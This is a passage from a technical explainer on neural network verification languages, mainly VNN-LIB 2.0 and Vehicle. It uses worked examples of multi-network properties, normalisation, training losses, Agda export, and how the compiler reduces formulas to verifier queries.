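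Real-valued queries use a second theory built from the first. It has the same model files, but `real` is its only number format. A file fits a declaration if the shapes match, even if the file uses `float32` or 8-bit integers. The theory interprets each file as a function on real numbers.

A query has only one network theory, so all its networks must use the same version of the ONNX operator set. Each ONNX file records the version it uses, and a later version can change what an operator does. Someone who wants to check a new controller against an older, published detector may therefore have to convert one of the files first. The proof is then about the converted file, so the objection to merging applies in a milder form.

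### Number formats that don't match

Both sides of a comparison must have the same number format, and so must all the terms in a sum. The standard has no automatic conversions, even from `float16` to `float32`, where conversion would be harmless.

This can prevent two networks from sharing an image. Suppose the detector takes 8-bit pixels, which are whole numbers from 0 to 255, and the controller takes `float32` values from 0 to 1. If `U` is the detector's image and `X` is the controller's, the author would want to write

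```
(assert (== U[0,0] (* 255.0 X[0,0])))
```

for the first pixel. A type checker rejects this line because `U` contains integers and `X` contains `float32` numbers. If both inputs used `float32`, the line would be legal and would express the rescaling that NESAL also leaves to the author.

The same rule can affect compressed networks. `isomorphic-to` permits different number formats and was designed partly with quantisation in mind. But if the original network returns `float32` numbers and the compressed one returns 8-bit integers, no assertion can compare their outputs. If their inputs differ in the same way, no assertion can require both networks to receive the same image. Many quantised ONNX files avoid the problem by accepting and returning `float32` numbers and converting them internally. For the rest, a real-valued query is needed.

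In a real-valued query, an 8-bit pixel can have the value 127.5, so a counterexample may be an image that no 8-bit camera could record. If engineers have converted a network from `float32` to `float16`, the query accounts for the rounded weights but can miss the coarser rounding during calculation, which is part of the difference they wanted to check.

### Long queries and missing quantifiers

Arrays shorten declarations, but assertions must still be written element by element. An author can't write "`X` equals `U`" for whole images, so two images of 784 pixels need 784 equalities. Limiting one of them to a box takes another 1,568 comparisons, two per pixel. For the controller with 224 × 224 colour images, the equalities alone number 150,528. An author can put them all inside one `and`, but still has to list every pair.

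Properties of classes also become long, because `argmax` isn't available. Fairness, for example, requires two similar applicants to receive the same class. Ignoring ties, a violation occurs when some class $c$ has the highest score for the first applicant and another class scores higher than $c$ for the second. With ten classes, each choice of $c$ needs nine comparisons for the first applicant and nine alternatives for the second, or 180 comparisons in total. *VNN-LIB Python*, the official package for reading the new format, can rewrite such a formula as a list of separate cases, which would have $10 \times 9 = 90$ entries here.

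Programs will normally generate these files, so their length mainly affects parsing time and storage. Daggitt reports that the new parsers are between 2 and 1,000 times faster than those of some existing verifiers. The length also makes queries hard for people to check. If the program that writes the file skips one of the 784 equalities, the two networks can receive images that differ in one pixel, and few readers would notice the omission.

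VNN-LIB 2.0 has no quantifiers, and a program that generates queries can't get around this. Every query checks whether suitable inputs exist, which is enough to look for a counterexample to a "for all" property but not to express the bank's guarantee to refused applicants. NESAL can't express that guarantee either. The designers have received proposals to add derivatives of networks and a standard proof format, but neither would remove this limit.

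## Vehicle: networks as typed functions inside formulas

In Vehicle, a neural network is a function like any other. To give a detector and a controller the same image, a user writes `detector x` and `controller x`, whereas a VNN-LIB 2.0 query needs a separate equality for every pixel. Vehicle's compiler produces the low-level queries, which users normally don't see. It can also turn the same specification into a training objective or into definitions for a theorem prover.

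The language is functional, so a specification is a list of definitions, not a sequence of instructions. It is also dependently typed, so types can contain values, which in practice are mostly array sizes. The examples below use the syntax of version 0.26.1, whose documentation was online in July 2026. Older papers differ slightly; for example, Daggitt and colleagues wrote `Rat` instead of `Real` in a 2024 draft.

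### The detector and the controller in Vehicle

The braking property for the two one-neuron networks looks like this:

```
type Image = Tensor Real [2]

@network
detector : Image -> Tensor Real [1]

@network
controller : Image -> Tensor Real [1]

validImage : Image -> Bool
validImage x = forall i . 0 <= x ! i <= 1

fires : Image -> Bool
fires x = detector x ! 0 >= 0.5

brakes : Image -> Bool
brakes x = controller x ! 0 >= 0.5

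@property
brakesWhenDetected : Bool
brakesWhenDetected = forall x .
  validImage x and fires x => brakes x
```

`Tensor Real [2]` is the type of arrays of two real numbers. Each `@network` declaration gives a network's name and the types of its input and output, but not its weights. Function arguments need no parentheses, and `!` indexes an array from zero, so `detector x ! 0` is the detector's first output on image `x`.

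The next three definitions are helper functions that keep the property short and readable, and other properties in the same file can reuse them. `@property` marks the statement that the user wants to check. The user writes what should be true and the compiler negates it, whereas VNN-LIB users have to write the negation themselves.

The `forall` in `validImage` ranges over the two positions `i` in the array, while the one in the property ranges over infinitely many images `x`. The type checker infers that `x` is an image from how the formula uses it. Because `x` is a user variable that belongs to neither network, there are no separate copies of the image that an author could forget to equate. The author must still specify the range in `validImage`. According to Vehicle's manual, omitting it for a network with normalised inputs leads to spurious counterexamples.

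#### From names to files

The user supplies the networks on the command line, with one `--network` option for each name:

```
vehicle verify \
  --specification braking.vcl \
  --network detector:detector.onnx \
  --network controller:controller.onnx \
  --verifier Marabou
```

Vehicle's *Verifying a specification* allows this repetition for specifications with more than one network. Because every file comes with a name, the order of the options doesn't matter. A Python function does the same thing with a dictionary of names and files.

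Like VNN-LIB 2.0, Vehicle does not detect when two networks of the same type are swapped. It also loads the networks from disk repeatedly during verification and does not detect if a file is replaced between loads.

Because the specification does not contain the weights, the same specification can serve many candidate networks. The ACAS Xu system, for example, has 45 networks with the same input and output types. A user can check a property of all 45 by running the command once for each network file, without editing the specification.

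Vehicle's *Networks* says that a declared network must be in ONNX format, have exactly one input array and one output array, and take no Boolean inputs. A network that takes an image and a separate list of camera settings therefore can't be declared, although VNN-LIB 2.0 allows it. The developers describe this as a gap in the implementation rather than a fundamental limit. Declarations also give no access to hidden layers, so a classifier that reads another network's hidden neurons would require splitting the ONNX file.

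### Comparing, chaining and reusing networks

The other patterns need no new syntax. To compare a compressed network with the original, an author can define a function that takes both networks as arguments:

```
agree : (Image -> Scores) -> (Image -> Scores) -> Image -> Bool
agree g h x = forall i .
  -epsilon <= g x ! i - h x ! i <= epsilon
```

The property is then `forall x . validImage x => agree original compressed x`. Languages that allow functions like `agree`, which take other functions as arguments, are called higher-order. `agree` works for any two networks of the right type, so a project with five compressed versions needs to define it only once.

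Chains are nested function calls. In this example, an encoder reduces an image of 784 pixels to 16 numbers, and a decoder turns those numbers back into an image. The requirement is that slightly disturbed versions of known images come back close to the originals:

```
type Image = Tensor Real [784]
type Code  = Tensor Real [16]

@network
encode : Image -> Code

@network
decode : Code -> Image

@parameter
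epsilon : Real

@parameter
delta : Real

@parameter(infer=True)
n : Nat

@dataset
images : Tensor Real [n, 784]

validImage : Image -> Bool
validImage x = forall i . 0 <= x ! i <= 1

within : Real -> Image -> Image -> Bool
within r x y = forall i . -r <= x ! i - y ! i <= r

@property
denoises : Tensor Bool [n]
denoises = foreach i . forall x .
  validImage x and within epsilon x (images ! i) =>
    within delta (decode (encode x)) (images ! i)
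```

Vehicle connects the two networks with the expression `decode (encode x)`, where VNN-LIB 2.0 would use 16 equalities and NESAL would use an "if".

A `@parameter` is a value that the user chooses when running the compiler, for example with `--parameter epsilon:0.05`. A `@dataset` is an array that the compiler reads from a file, here with `--dataset images:digits.idx`. The compiler infers `n`, the number of images, from that file. Cordeiro and colleagues use the same combination in a robustness specification. `foreach` builds an array with one entry per image, so `denoises` is a list of $n$ separate statements, and the user can trace a failure to a particular image.

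The specification uses a dataset, rather than simply requiring that every valid image come back nearly unchanged, because no encoder and decoder of these sizes could satisfy that requirement. By the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, a continuous encoder must give the same code to some image and its negative, with at least one pixel that is 0 in one and 1 in the other. The decoder returns the same result for both, so it is wrong by at least 0.5 on that pixel for one of them.

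Monotonicity applies one network twice. It is the example that Daggitt and colleagues chose for the project's page in the Python package index, where the output has to rise with the third input. One way to write it is:

```
type Input = Tensor Real [3]

@network
score : Input -> Tensor Real [1]

validInput : Input -> Bool
validInput x = forall i . 0 <= x ! i <= 1

sameExcept : Index 3 -> Input -> Input -> Bool
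sameExcept k x y = forall i . i != k => x ! i == y ! i

@property
monotonic : Bool
monotonic = forall x y .
  validInput x and validInput y and
  sameExcept 2 x y and x ! 2 <= y ! 2 =>
    score x ! 0 <= score y ! 0
```

`Index 3` is the type of zero-based positions in an array of length 3, so `sameExcept 2` refers to the third input. `score` needs only one declaration and one file, however many times the formula applies it.

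Fairness can reuse `sameExcept`. If the first input is the sensitive feature and a score of at least 0.5 means acceptance, the property is:

```
@property
fair : Bool
fair = forall x y .
  validInput x and validInput y and sameExcept 0 x y and
  score x ! 0 >= 0.5 => score y ! 0 >= 0.5
```

One implication is enough, because the formula covers every pair of applicants in both orders.

Vehicle also has `exists`, so it can express the bank's guarantee to refused applicants. But the verification backend can't verify this guarantee, because it rejects formulas that put "there exists" inside "for all".

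### What the type checker rejects

Vehicle's documentation gives two examples of errors involving array sizes. In the tutorial's ACAS Xu specification, inputs have positions 0 to 4, so setting a measurement's position to 5 causes a type error. *Tensors* gives the example of a matrix declared as 2 × 2 but written with three numbers per row.

The same rules apply to network applications. Suppose that the controller takes larger images than the detector:

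```
@network
controller : Tensor Real [3, 224, 224] -> Tensor Real [4]

@network
detector : Tensor Real [3, 112, 112] -> Tensor Real [1]

@property
wrongSize : Bool
wrongSize = forall x .
  detector x ! 0 >= 0.5 => controller x ! 3 > controller x ! 0
```

`detector x` requires `x` to be a 112 × 112 image and `controller x` requires it to be 224 × 224. No type satisfies both, so the compiler stops before it calls a verifier.

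This mistake can go undetected in VNN-LIB 2.0. If a script equates the two images pixel by pixel and stops at the end of the smaller one, the resulting query is still legal. The detector then receives only the top left quarter of the controller's image, so it misses a stop sign on the right-hand side of the road.

To fix the Vehicle version, the author has to say how the large image becomes a small one. For images of four pixels in a row and a detector that takes two, the function could be

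```
shrink : Tensor Real [4] -> Tensor Real [2]
shrink x = [ (x ! 0 + x ! 1) / 2, (x ! 2 + x ! 3) / 2 ]
```

and the detector's condition would use `detector (shrink x)`. The type checker confirms that the result has two pixels. It can't confirm that these are the right averages.

Type checking also catches many cases where networks are applied in the wrong order. Writing `encode (decode x)` in the denoising property would cause a type error, because `x` has 784 elements and `decode` takes 16. If both networks took and returned arrays of the same size, the wrong order would type-check.

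### The embedding gap

People state requirements in metres and degrees, but most networks take inputs that someone has shifted and scaled into a small range around zero. The tutorial for Vehicle calls these the problem space and the input space. Its ACAS Xu specification defines a function `normalise`, which subtracts a typical value from each measurement and divides by the width of its range. For the distance $d$ to the intruder, this is

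$$\frac{d - 19791.091}{60261}.$$

The tutorial's property concerns intruders between 1,500 and 1,800 metres away, or about −0.3035 to −0.2986 in the network's units. Anyone writing VNN-LIB or NESAL by hand has to calculate these numbers, and a reviewer has to convert them back to metres. In Vehicle, the author applies the network to `normalise x` and writes the bounds as 1500 and 1800.

Counterexamples come back in the original units as well. For one of the 45 networks, the tutorial reports a counterexample with an intruder 1,799.99 metres away. (Its heading is 3.099997 radians, although the property covers only headings of at least 3.10. The difference is presumably due to rounding and has no practical importance, but a strict checker would reject this counterexample.)

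With several networks, each can have its own conversion. For a detector that takes pixels from 0 to 255, the author can define

```
toBytes : Image -> Image
toBytes x = foreach i . 255 * x ! i
```

and write `detector (toBytes x)` next to `controller x`. Vehicle treats both inputs as real numbers, so the mismatched number formats that VNN-LIB 2.0 rejects don't arise.

#### Three steps from network to system

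Daggitt and colleagues use "embedding gap" for something more specific than a mismatch of units. They consider a conventional program $s$ that calls a network $f$. An embedding function $e$ converts real quantities into network inputs, and an unembedding function $u$ converts the outputs back, so the program actually uses $u \circ f \circ e$. Proving that the whole system has a property $\Psi$ takes three steps:

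1. $\forall h.\ \Phi(h) \Rightarrow \Psi(s(h))$: the program is safe with any component that satisfies $\Phi$, a property in real-world units.
2. $\forall g.\ \Xi(g) \Rightarrow \Phi(u \circ g \circ e)$: a network that satisfies $\Xi$, a property in its own units, satisfies $\Phi$ once the conversions are in place.
3. $\Xi(f)$: the trained network satisfies $\Xi$.

Interactive theorem provers, in which people build proofs that a computer checks, are good at the first step, and neural network verifiers are good at the third. Neither suits the second, and Daggitt and colleagues call this missing link the embedding gap. In Vehicle, the user writes $\Phi$, $e$ and $u$, and Vehicle derives $\Xi$ automatically.

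The tutorial has a type `UnnormalisedInput` for measurements in real units, but defines it as another name for `Input`. The type checker therefore reports no error if someone forgets `normalise` and applies the network directly to metres, and the verifier checks a property that nobody intended. The type checker also can't detect a wrong constant in `normalise`. The conversion functions in a Vehicle specification therefore need at least as careful a review as the property.

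### Training networks with the same specification

Networks often fail to learn a required property from data alone. Adversarial training can help with robustness, but it optimises for one particular property, as Vehicle's *Property-Driven Training* explains. Vehicle can turn any suitable `@property` into a loss function that measures how badly a network violates it. Ordinary training methods can then reduce this loss together with the usual prediction error.

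The translation uses a differentiable logic, which replaces true and false with numbers. In one such logic, DL2, the loss for $a \ge b$ is $\max(0, b - a)$, "and" becomes addition and "or" becomes multiplication. "If $A$ then $B$" means "not $A$, or $B$". Suppose that braking requires an output of 1.2, the threshold at which the toy controller fails. Ignoring the difference between $<$ and $\le$, the loss for a valid image $x$ is

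$$\max(0,\ g(x) - 0.5) \cdot \max(0,\ 1.2 - f(x)).$$

At $(0.6, 0.95)$, the detector's output is 0.55 and the controller's is 1.15, so the loss is $0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.0025$. The loss is zero wherever the detector detects nothing or the controller brakes hard enough.

According to Vehicle's *Training with a specification*, the loss function used in training takes one Python function for each network that the property mentions. The loss above falls if the controller's output rises or the detector's output drops. If the optimiser can change both networks, it may make the detector miss stop signs, and the property would then hold vacuously. The user should therefore keep a specification network's weights fixed and give the optimiser only the controller's.

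Training can't replace verification. The loss comes from a sample of inputs, and the toy controller's violations cover only 1% of the input square, so a sample can easily miss them. Daggitt and colleagues say that a trained network may still violate the specification. They also say that any well-typed specification has a loss function under some differentiable logic, so in principle the bank could train a network towards its guarantee to refused applicants, even though Vehicle can't verify that guarantee.

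The 2025 paper by Daggitt and colleagues lists five differentiable logics, but the documentation lists only DL2 and one named after Vehicle. The documentation is also inconsistent about which is the default, so it is safest to choose one explicitly.

### Exporting to a theorem prover: the car in the crosswind

The case study in the 2025 paper applies all three steps to a simple self-driving car. The car travels along a straight road six metres wide while a crosswind pushes it sideways. A small three-layer network takes the current and previous readings from a position sensor and outputs a change in sideways velocity. The aim is to prove that the car never leaves the road if the wind speed changes by at most 1 per time step and the sensor is off by at most 0.25 metres.

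The network has to satisfy this condition, where $r$ is the current reading, $r'$ the previous one and $c(r, r')$ the network's output after any conversion of units:

$$|r| \le 3.25 \wedge |r'| \le 3.25 \Rightarrow |c(r, r') + 2r - r'| < 1.25.$$

The numbers come from the physics. In each step, the position changes by the velocity plus the wind speed. Working through two steps, nearly everything cancels, and the car's next distance from the centre line is

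$$(\text{change in wind}) - 2\,(\text{current sensor error}) + (\text{previous sensor error}) + (c(r, r') + 2r - r').$$

The first three terms are at most 1, 0.5 and 0.25 in size, and the fourth is just under 1.25 at most. They add up to less than 3, so the car stays on the road. The next reading is then at most 3.25, so the condition applies again at the next step and at every later step. The wind can grow arbitrarily strong, provided it does so gradually.

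Daggitt and colleagues proved this part in the theorem prover Agda. Marabou proved the condition for the network, which takes its readings scaled as $(r + 4)/8$, so the limits of ±3.25 metres appear in the queries as 0.09375 and 0.90625. A simpler version of the specification in Vehicle's *Exporting to Agda* omits the scaling and also type-checks, but it is correct only for a network that takes metres directly.

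Vehicle joins the two parts by exporting the specification as Agda code. The export leaves out the network because theorem provers can't handle large networks. Daggitt and colleagues report that the largest network verified entirely in an interactive theorem prover had a few hundred neurons. In the exported file, `controller` is a postulate, a function that Agda assumes to exist without a definition. Its safety condition appears as a theorem, which Agda justifies by calling Vehicle to look up the stored verification result.

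That result includes a hash, or digital fingerprint, of every network file. If someone retrains the controller, the hash no longer matches and the check fails. But Agda runs the check only when it first processes the exported file or when that file changes, so it can miss a change to a network during a session. Agda also accepts the stored result without proof, because Vehicle doesn't yet produce a proof that Agda could check. Daggitt and colleagues proved in Agda that the compiler's translations to queries and loss functions are sound, but only for networks that calculate with exact real numbers. Their proof doesn't cover the export to theorem provers.

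They believe this is the first modular proof, using both kinds of prover, of a complete program with a neural component. They also call the car a toy scenario. It has only one network, with two inputs, so it doesn't test Vehicle's support for several networks.

The export can handle specifications with several networks. Vehicle's *Exporting a specification to an ITP* describes how all networks in a specification become postulates in Agda, or their equivalents in the theorem provers Rocq and Isabelle. For the braking property, the Agda export would contain two unknown functions and a theorem that relates them, and retraining either network would invalidate the stored result. The Isabelle version doesn't use stored results, so the user has to make sure the theorem still matches the files.

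## From a Vehicle formula to verifier queries

Variables in a Vehicle formula can stand for quantities that no network reads directly, such as a distance in metres. A VNN-LIB query contains only the inputs and outputs of networks, so Vehicle's compiler must rewrite everything else in terms of those. *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* (Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey, 2024) describes how. The paper's current version targets VNN-LIB 2.0, so one query can refer to several networks.

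### Solving for variables that the query can't contain

Their first example concerns a network $f$ with two inputs and one output:

$$\exists a_0, a_1.\ a_0 > 0 \wedge a_1 > 0 \wedge f(a_0 + a_1,\ a_0 - a_1) > 0.$$

The network receives only the sum and the difference of $a_0$ and $a_1$. Daggitt and colleagues call $a_0$ and $a_1$ user variables, because the user quantified them in the specification. The network's inputs $x_0$ and $x_1$ and its output $y$ are network variables.

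In SMT-LIB, a compiler could declare all five variables and assert that $x_0 = a_0 + a_1$ and $x_1 = a_0 - a_1$. VNN-LIB deliberately has no user variables, because most verifiers that handle larger networks work by pushing a region of inputs through the layers. The compiler therefore has to solve the two equations:

$$a_0 = \tfrac{1}{2}(x_0 + x_1), \qquad a_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(x_0 - x_1).$$

It then replaces $a_0$ and $a_1$ wherever they occur, which gives this query:

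```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input  X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))

(assert (> (* 0.5 (+ X[0] X[1])) 0.0))
(assert (> (* 0.5 (- X[0] X[1])) 0.0))
(assert (> Y[0] 0.0))
```

If a verifier returns the input $(3, -1)$, the same equations convert it back to $a_0 = 1$ and $a_1 = 2$.

Two equations are easy to solve by hand, but a 28 × 28 image gives 784. Gaussian elimination, the textbook method, can take a number of steps proportional to $784^3$, which is about 480 million. For a 224 × 224 colour image, the cube is about $3.4 \times 10^{15}$. Much of the algorithm exists to avoid this work.

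### The braking property, step by step

The property for the one-neuron detector and controller was

```
forall x . validImage x and fires x => brakes x
```

The compiler first negates it, because a verifier can only search for a solution. "Not" moves inwards until it reaches a comparison and reverses it, so "not at least 0.5" becomes "less than 0.5". With the helper functions written out, the question is whether some $x$ satisfies

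$$0 \le x \le 1, \quad \mathrm{detector}(x)_0 \ge 0.5, \quad \mathrm{controller}(x)_0 < 0.5,$$

where the first condition applies to every pixel.

Next, the compiler replaces each network application with a new pair of variables, one for the input and one for the output, and notes what the input has to equal. Let the pairs be $U, V$ for the detector and $X, Y$ for the controller. The constraints are now

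$$0 \le x \le 1, \quad U = x, \quad X = x, \quad V_0 \ge 0.5, \quad Y_0 < 0.5.$$

Daggitt and colleagues call this intermediate form a proto-query. It no longer contains any function calls, but it still contains the user variable $x$. Since $X = x$, the compiler can write $X$ in place of $x$ everywhere:

$$0 \le X \le 1, \quad U = X, \quad V_0 \ge 0.5, \quad Y_0 < 0.5.$$

In the last step, it splits each comparison between arrays into comparisons between their elements, because VNN-LIB 2.0 has no shorter notation for them. The result is the stop-sign query that took eight assertions to write by hand. The equalities between the two images come from the two uses of `x` in the formula.

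### Whole tensors first, elements if necessary

In the braking example, the compiler replaced the whole image at once. It would have done the same for an image of any size. Local robustness usually works this way too. If the formula applies a classifier to `image + perturbation`, with a known image, the noted equality is

$$X = \mathrm{image} + \mathrm{perturbation},$$

and one subtraction of arrays gives $\mathrm{perturbation} = X - \mathrm{image}$.

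This doesn't work when the formula treats elements differently. In the example with the sum and difference, no single equation gives the array $a$ in terms of $X$. The compiler then splits the equality into

$$X_0 = a_0 + a_1, \qquad X_1 = a_0 - a_1$$

and eliminates the elements of $a$ one at a time. The first equation gives $a_0 = X_0 - a_1$. Substituting this into the second gives $X_1 = X_0 - 2a_1$, and therefore $a_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(X_0 - X_1)$.

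To make this fallback possible, the compiler gives every array a hierarchy of variables. A 28 × 28 image has one variable for the whole image, 28 for its rows and 784 for its pixels. The compiler tries to solve for the image, then for each row, then for each pixel in the rows that remain. If it can't solve for a single pixel, it reports an error.

The way an author writes a formula can therefore affect its compile time. Adding two images as whole arrays gives the compiler one equation, while building the same sum pixel by pixel gives it a list of 784 expressions, which the published algorithm has to take apart.

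The self-driving car in the crosswind needs elimination by element, but only for two numbers. Solving $x_0 = (r+4)/8$ and $x_1 = (r'+4)/8$ for the current and previous sensor readings gives $r = 8x_0 - 4$ and $r' = 8x_1 - 4$. With $y$ as the network's output, the quantity that the safety condition limits becomes

$$y + 2(8x_0 - 4) - (8x_1 - 4) = 16x_0 - 8x_1 + y - 4.$$

A violation means this expression is at least 1.25 or at most −1.25. *Formal Verification of Neural-Cyber-Physical systems* (Daggitt, 2026) shows the two queries that Vehicle generates for Marabou, and the road's six-metre width is hard to recognise in either. One contains $16x_0 - 8x_1 + y \le 2.75$, and the other contains $16x_0 - 8x_1 + y \ge 5.25$, written with all its signs reversed.

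### Trees of queries

Some properties need several queries. For example, the braking property holds trivially if the detector never fires, so an author may want to rule that out in the same property:

```
@property
brakesAndDetects : Bool
brakesAndDetects =
  (forall x . validImage x and fires x => brakes x) and
  (exists x . validImage x and fires x)
```

The first half holds if a query has no solution, and the second half holds if another query has one. The compiler therefore produces a tree:

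```
and
 |-- NO solution:  validImage x, fires x, not (brakes x)
 |-- a solution:   validImage x, fires x
```

With the original thresholds of 0.5, the first query is unsatisfiable and $(1, 1)$ satisfies the second, so the property holds. If the detector's output had to reach 1.2 for it to fire, the first query would still be unsatisfiable, but the second would be too, because the output never exceeds 1. Vehicle would then report that the property is false. No single VNN-LIB query can express this property, because it requires the first query to be unsatisfiable and the second to be satisfiable.

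Alternatives inside a quantifier can also multiply queries. Vehicle's manual warns that three features are likely to do this: `if`, `or` under `exists`, and `and` under `forall`. The last is included because negation turns "and" into "or". The denoising property requires each of 784 pixels to stay within an upper and a lower limit, so there are 1,568 alternative ways to violate it for every image in the dataset.

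VNN-LIB supports `or`, so one query can contain all these alternatives. The compiler merges proto-queries whenever they give the same solutions for the user variables. A format without `or` needs a separate query for each alternative, which is why the car's property became two Marabou queries.

Merging is impossible if the alternatives have different solutions. Suppose that a network receives half of a measurement $x$ when $x$ is at least 0, and $x$ itself when it is negative. The compiler turns this `if` into

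$$(x \ge 0 \wedge X = x/2)\ \vee\ (x < 0 \wedge X = x).$$

In the first case $x = 2X$, and in the second $x = X$. A requirement such as $x \le 10$ therefore becomes $X \le 5$ in one query and $X \le 10$ in the other.

Inputs that can take only a few values cause a related problem. In a fairness property, gender might be a number that is always 0 or 1. An author can write this as "$x_0 = 0$ or $x_0 = 1$", but two applicants then give four combinations. Cordeiro and colleagues note that each such "or" drastically increases the computation needed for verification, so most people write $0 \le x_0 \le 1$ instead. A verifier can then return an applicant whose gender is 0.005, a meaningless value. Vehicle leaves this choice to the author.

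The compiler saves the queries as separate files, together with a plan for combining the answers. It can write the queries in Marabou's format or as VNN-LIB, but Marabou is the only verifier that Vehicle can run directly. To use another verifier, the user has to run it on the VNN-LIB files and work out the property's status from the answers.

### Two applications that turn out to be one

Every application in a formula gets its own variables, even if the formula contains the same application twice. Each extra copy of a network adds neurons for the verifier to analyze, and solving time can grow exponentially with the number of copies. The compiler therefore removes duplicate applications before it writes the query.

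Comparing the text of the applications would miss some of them. This formula asks whether the one-neuron controller can return a value between 0.4 and 0.6, but it writes the second input as a list of the first input's elements:

```
exists x . validImage x and
  controller x ! 0 > 0.4 and
  controller [x ! 0, x ! 1] ! 0 < 0.6
```

Let $X, Y$ be the variables for the first application and $U, V$ those for the second. The noted equalities are

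$$X = x, \qquad U_0 = x_0, \qquad U_1 = x_1.$$

The first one eliminates $x$, which leaves

$$0 \le X \le 1, \quad U_0 = X_0, \quad U_1 = X_1, \quad Y_0 > 0.4, \quad V_0 < 0.6.$$

To find duplicates, the compiler treats the inputs as points in a graph and draws a line between any two that the constraints make equal. Points that are connected, directly or through other points, must have the same value. Here there is no line between the arrays $X$ and $U$. There is one between their first elements, however, and another between their second elements, so the arrays are equal after all. The two applications must then have the same output too, and the compiler replaces $U$ with $X$ and $V$ with $Y$:

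$$0 \le X \le 1, \quad Y_0 > 0.4, \quad Y_0 < 0.6.$$

The query now has one copy of the controller instead of two. The input $(0.5, 0.5)$ satisfies it, since the controller returns 0.5.

This search must come after the user variables are removed, because an equality elsewhere in the formula can make two inputs equal. If a formula contains `f u`, `f v` and `u == v`, one application is enough. The paper's main example applies one network four times, to 2 × 2 arrays. Three of the inputs turn out to be equal and the fourth shares only its first row with them, so two applications remain. Monotonicity and fairness properties still need two applications, because the two inputs can differ in one feature.

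The paper's query for its main example names the two remaining applications `f1` and `f2` but doesn't say that they are the same network. The part of VNN-LIB 2.0 that the paper targets leaves out `equal-to`, the line that would specify this. The query therefore omits the same information that merged files lose, although Daggitt and colleagues criticise merging for losing it.

### A chain of two networks

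An earlier example used an autoencoder that stored only the mean of two pixels and returned it twice. Split into an encoder and a decoder, it computes

$$\mathrm{encode}(x_0, x_1) = \tfrac{1}{2}(x_0 + x_1), \qquad \mathrm{decode}(c) = (c, c).$$

Suppose that the first pixel must never come back more than 0.4 darker than it was:

```
forall x . validImage x =>
  decode (encode x) ! 0 >= x ! 0 - 0.4
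```

After negation, the compiler works from the outside in. It first replaces the decoder's application with an input $C$ and an output $D$:

$$0 \le x \le 1, \quad D_0 < x_0 - 0.4, \quad \text{with the note } C = \mathrm{encode}(x).$$

The note contains a network application, so the compiler processes it the same way. It gives the encoder an input $X$ and an output $E$, rewrites the note as $C = E$, and adds a new note, $X = x$. The new note contains no network application, so the process stops. A chain of ten networks would take ten rounds.

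Only $x$ remains to be eliminated, and $X = x$ does that. The final query is:

```
(declare-network encode
  (declare-input  X real [2])
  (declare-output E real [1]))

(declare-network decode
  (declare-input  C real [1])
  (declare-output D real [2]))

(assert (>= X[0] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (>= X[1] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[1] 1.0))

(assert (== C[0] E[0]))
(assert (< D[0] (- X[0] 0.4)))
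```

It is satisfiable. For the image $(1, 0)$, the encoder returns 0.5 and the decoder returns $(0.5, 0.5)$, which is 0.5 too dark in the first pixel.

If the formula doubled the code between the two networks, the query would contain $C = 2E$. The compiler wouldn't have to solve this equation for either variable, because both are network variables and can stay in the query.

### "For all" inside "there exists"

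The algorithm rejects formulas that nest one kind of quantifier inside the other, such as the bank's guarantee that for every refused applicant, there is some small change that would get them accepted. Negation turns the outer "for all" into "there exists" and the inner "there exists" into "for all". The compiler can turn the outer "there exists" into a search for a refused applicant, but it stops with an error at the inner "for all".

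What matters is the meaning of the formula and not which keywords it contains. The formula

```
forall y . not (forall x . f x != y)
```

uses only `forall`, but it says that every $y$ is the output for some $x$, so it mixes the two kinds of quantifier. On the other hand, `brakesAndDetects` is acceptable although it uses both `forall` and `exists`, because neither is inside the other.

The published rule also rejects some harmless formulas. In

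```
exists y . f y ! 0 > 0 and (forall x . f x ! 0 < 2)
```

the inner part doesn't depend on `y`. The algorithm stops there anyway, because it has found a `forall` inside an `exists`. The author can fix this by moving the inner part out:

```
(exists y . f y ! 0 > 0) and (forall x . f x ! 0 < 2)
```

Daggitt and colleagues describe the restriction as an unavoidable result of current verifiers. Bollig's logic allows any mixture of quantifiers and is still decidable for ReLU networks, so the limit isn't mathematical. But mixing quantifiers does change the kind of problem. Bollig shows that deciding formulas with only "there exists" is NP-complete, which means that a proposed solution is quick to check. The usual argument, which Wurm describes, is that one can guess which case each ReLU is in and then solve a linear program. For the bank, a guessed applicant isn't enough, because someone would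 still have to show that no small change helps.

The workaround is to train a second network to suggest the change. In Vehicle, this is an ordinary chain of the two networks, where `score (suggest x)` replaces the inner "there exists".

### Transformations that the compiler can't undo

The other restriction is on how a formula may transform a variable before passing it to a network. The compiler relies on a separate equation solver and accepts only transformations that the solver can invert. If the solver handles linear equations, a formula can shift, scale and linearly combine variables. A more powerful solver would allow more kinds of transformation.

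Averaging is a simple example of a transformation that loses information. Suppose that a detector receives the mean of each pair of pixels. For the first pair, the equation is

$$U_0 = \tfrac{1}{2}(x_0 + x_1).$$

It gives $x_0 = 2U_0 - x_1$, but no equation is left for $x_1$. If the formula applies no other network to $x$, the published algorithm reports an error.

The question still has a simple answer. After the substitution, the limits on the two pixels are

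$$0 \le x_1 \le 1, \qquad 0 \le 2U_0 - x_1 \le 1.$$

So $x_1$ must be at least 0 and at least $2U_0 - 1$, and at most 1 and at most $2U_0$. A suitable $x_1$ exists exactly when each lower limit is no greater than each upper limit, which simplifies to $0 \le U_0 \le 1$. This method is called Fourier–Motzkin elimination, and the 2025 Vehicle paper by Daggitt and colleagues lists it among the compiler's techniques. It can take a lot of computation, since ten lower limits and ten upper limits produce a hundred new inequalities.

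Averaging causes no problem if the property also applies a controller to the full image. The equality $X = x$ then determines every pixel, so $U_0 = \tfrac{1}{2}(X_0 + X_1)$ can stay in the query as an ordinary constraint. A detector that causes an error in a property about it alone can therefore work in a property that also includes the controller.

The algorithm also supports non-linear formulas in principle, but Vehicle rejects expressions such as `x * x` and `x * y` when verifying, because Marabou accepts only linear constraints. Even a better equation solver could produce solutions that VNN-LIB can't express. If a network receives $X = x^2$, then $x$ is $\sqrt{X}$ or $-\sqrt{X}$, and VNN-LIB has no square roots. The solver would have to find an equivalent condition without them, such as $X > 4$ instead of $x > 2$ for the positive root.

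#### Explaining a rejection

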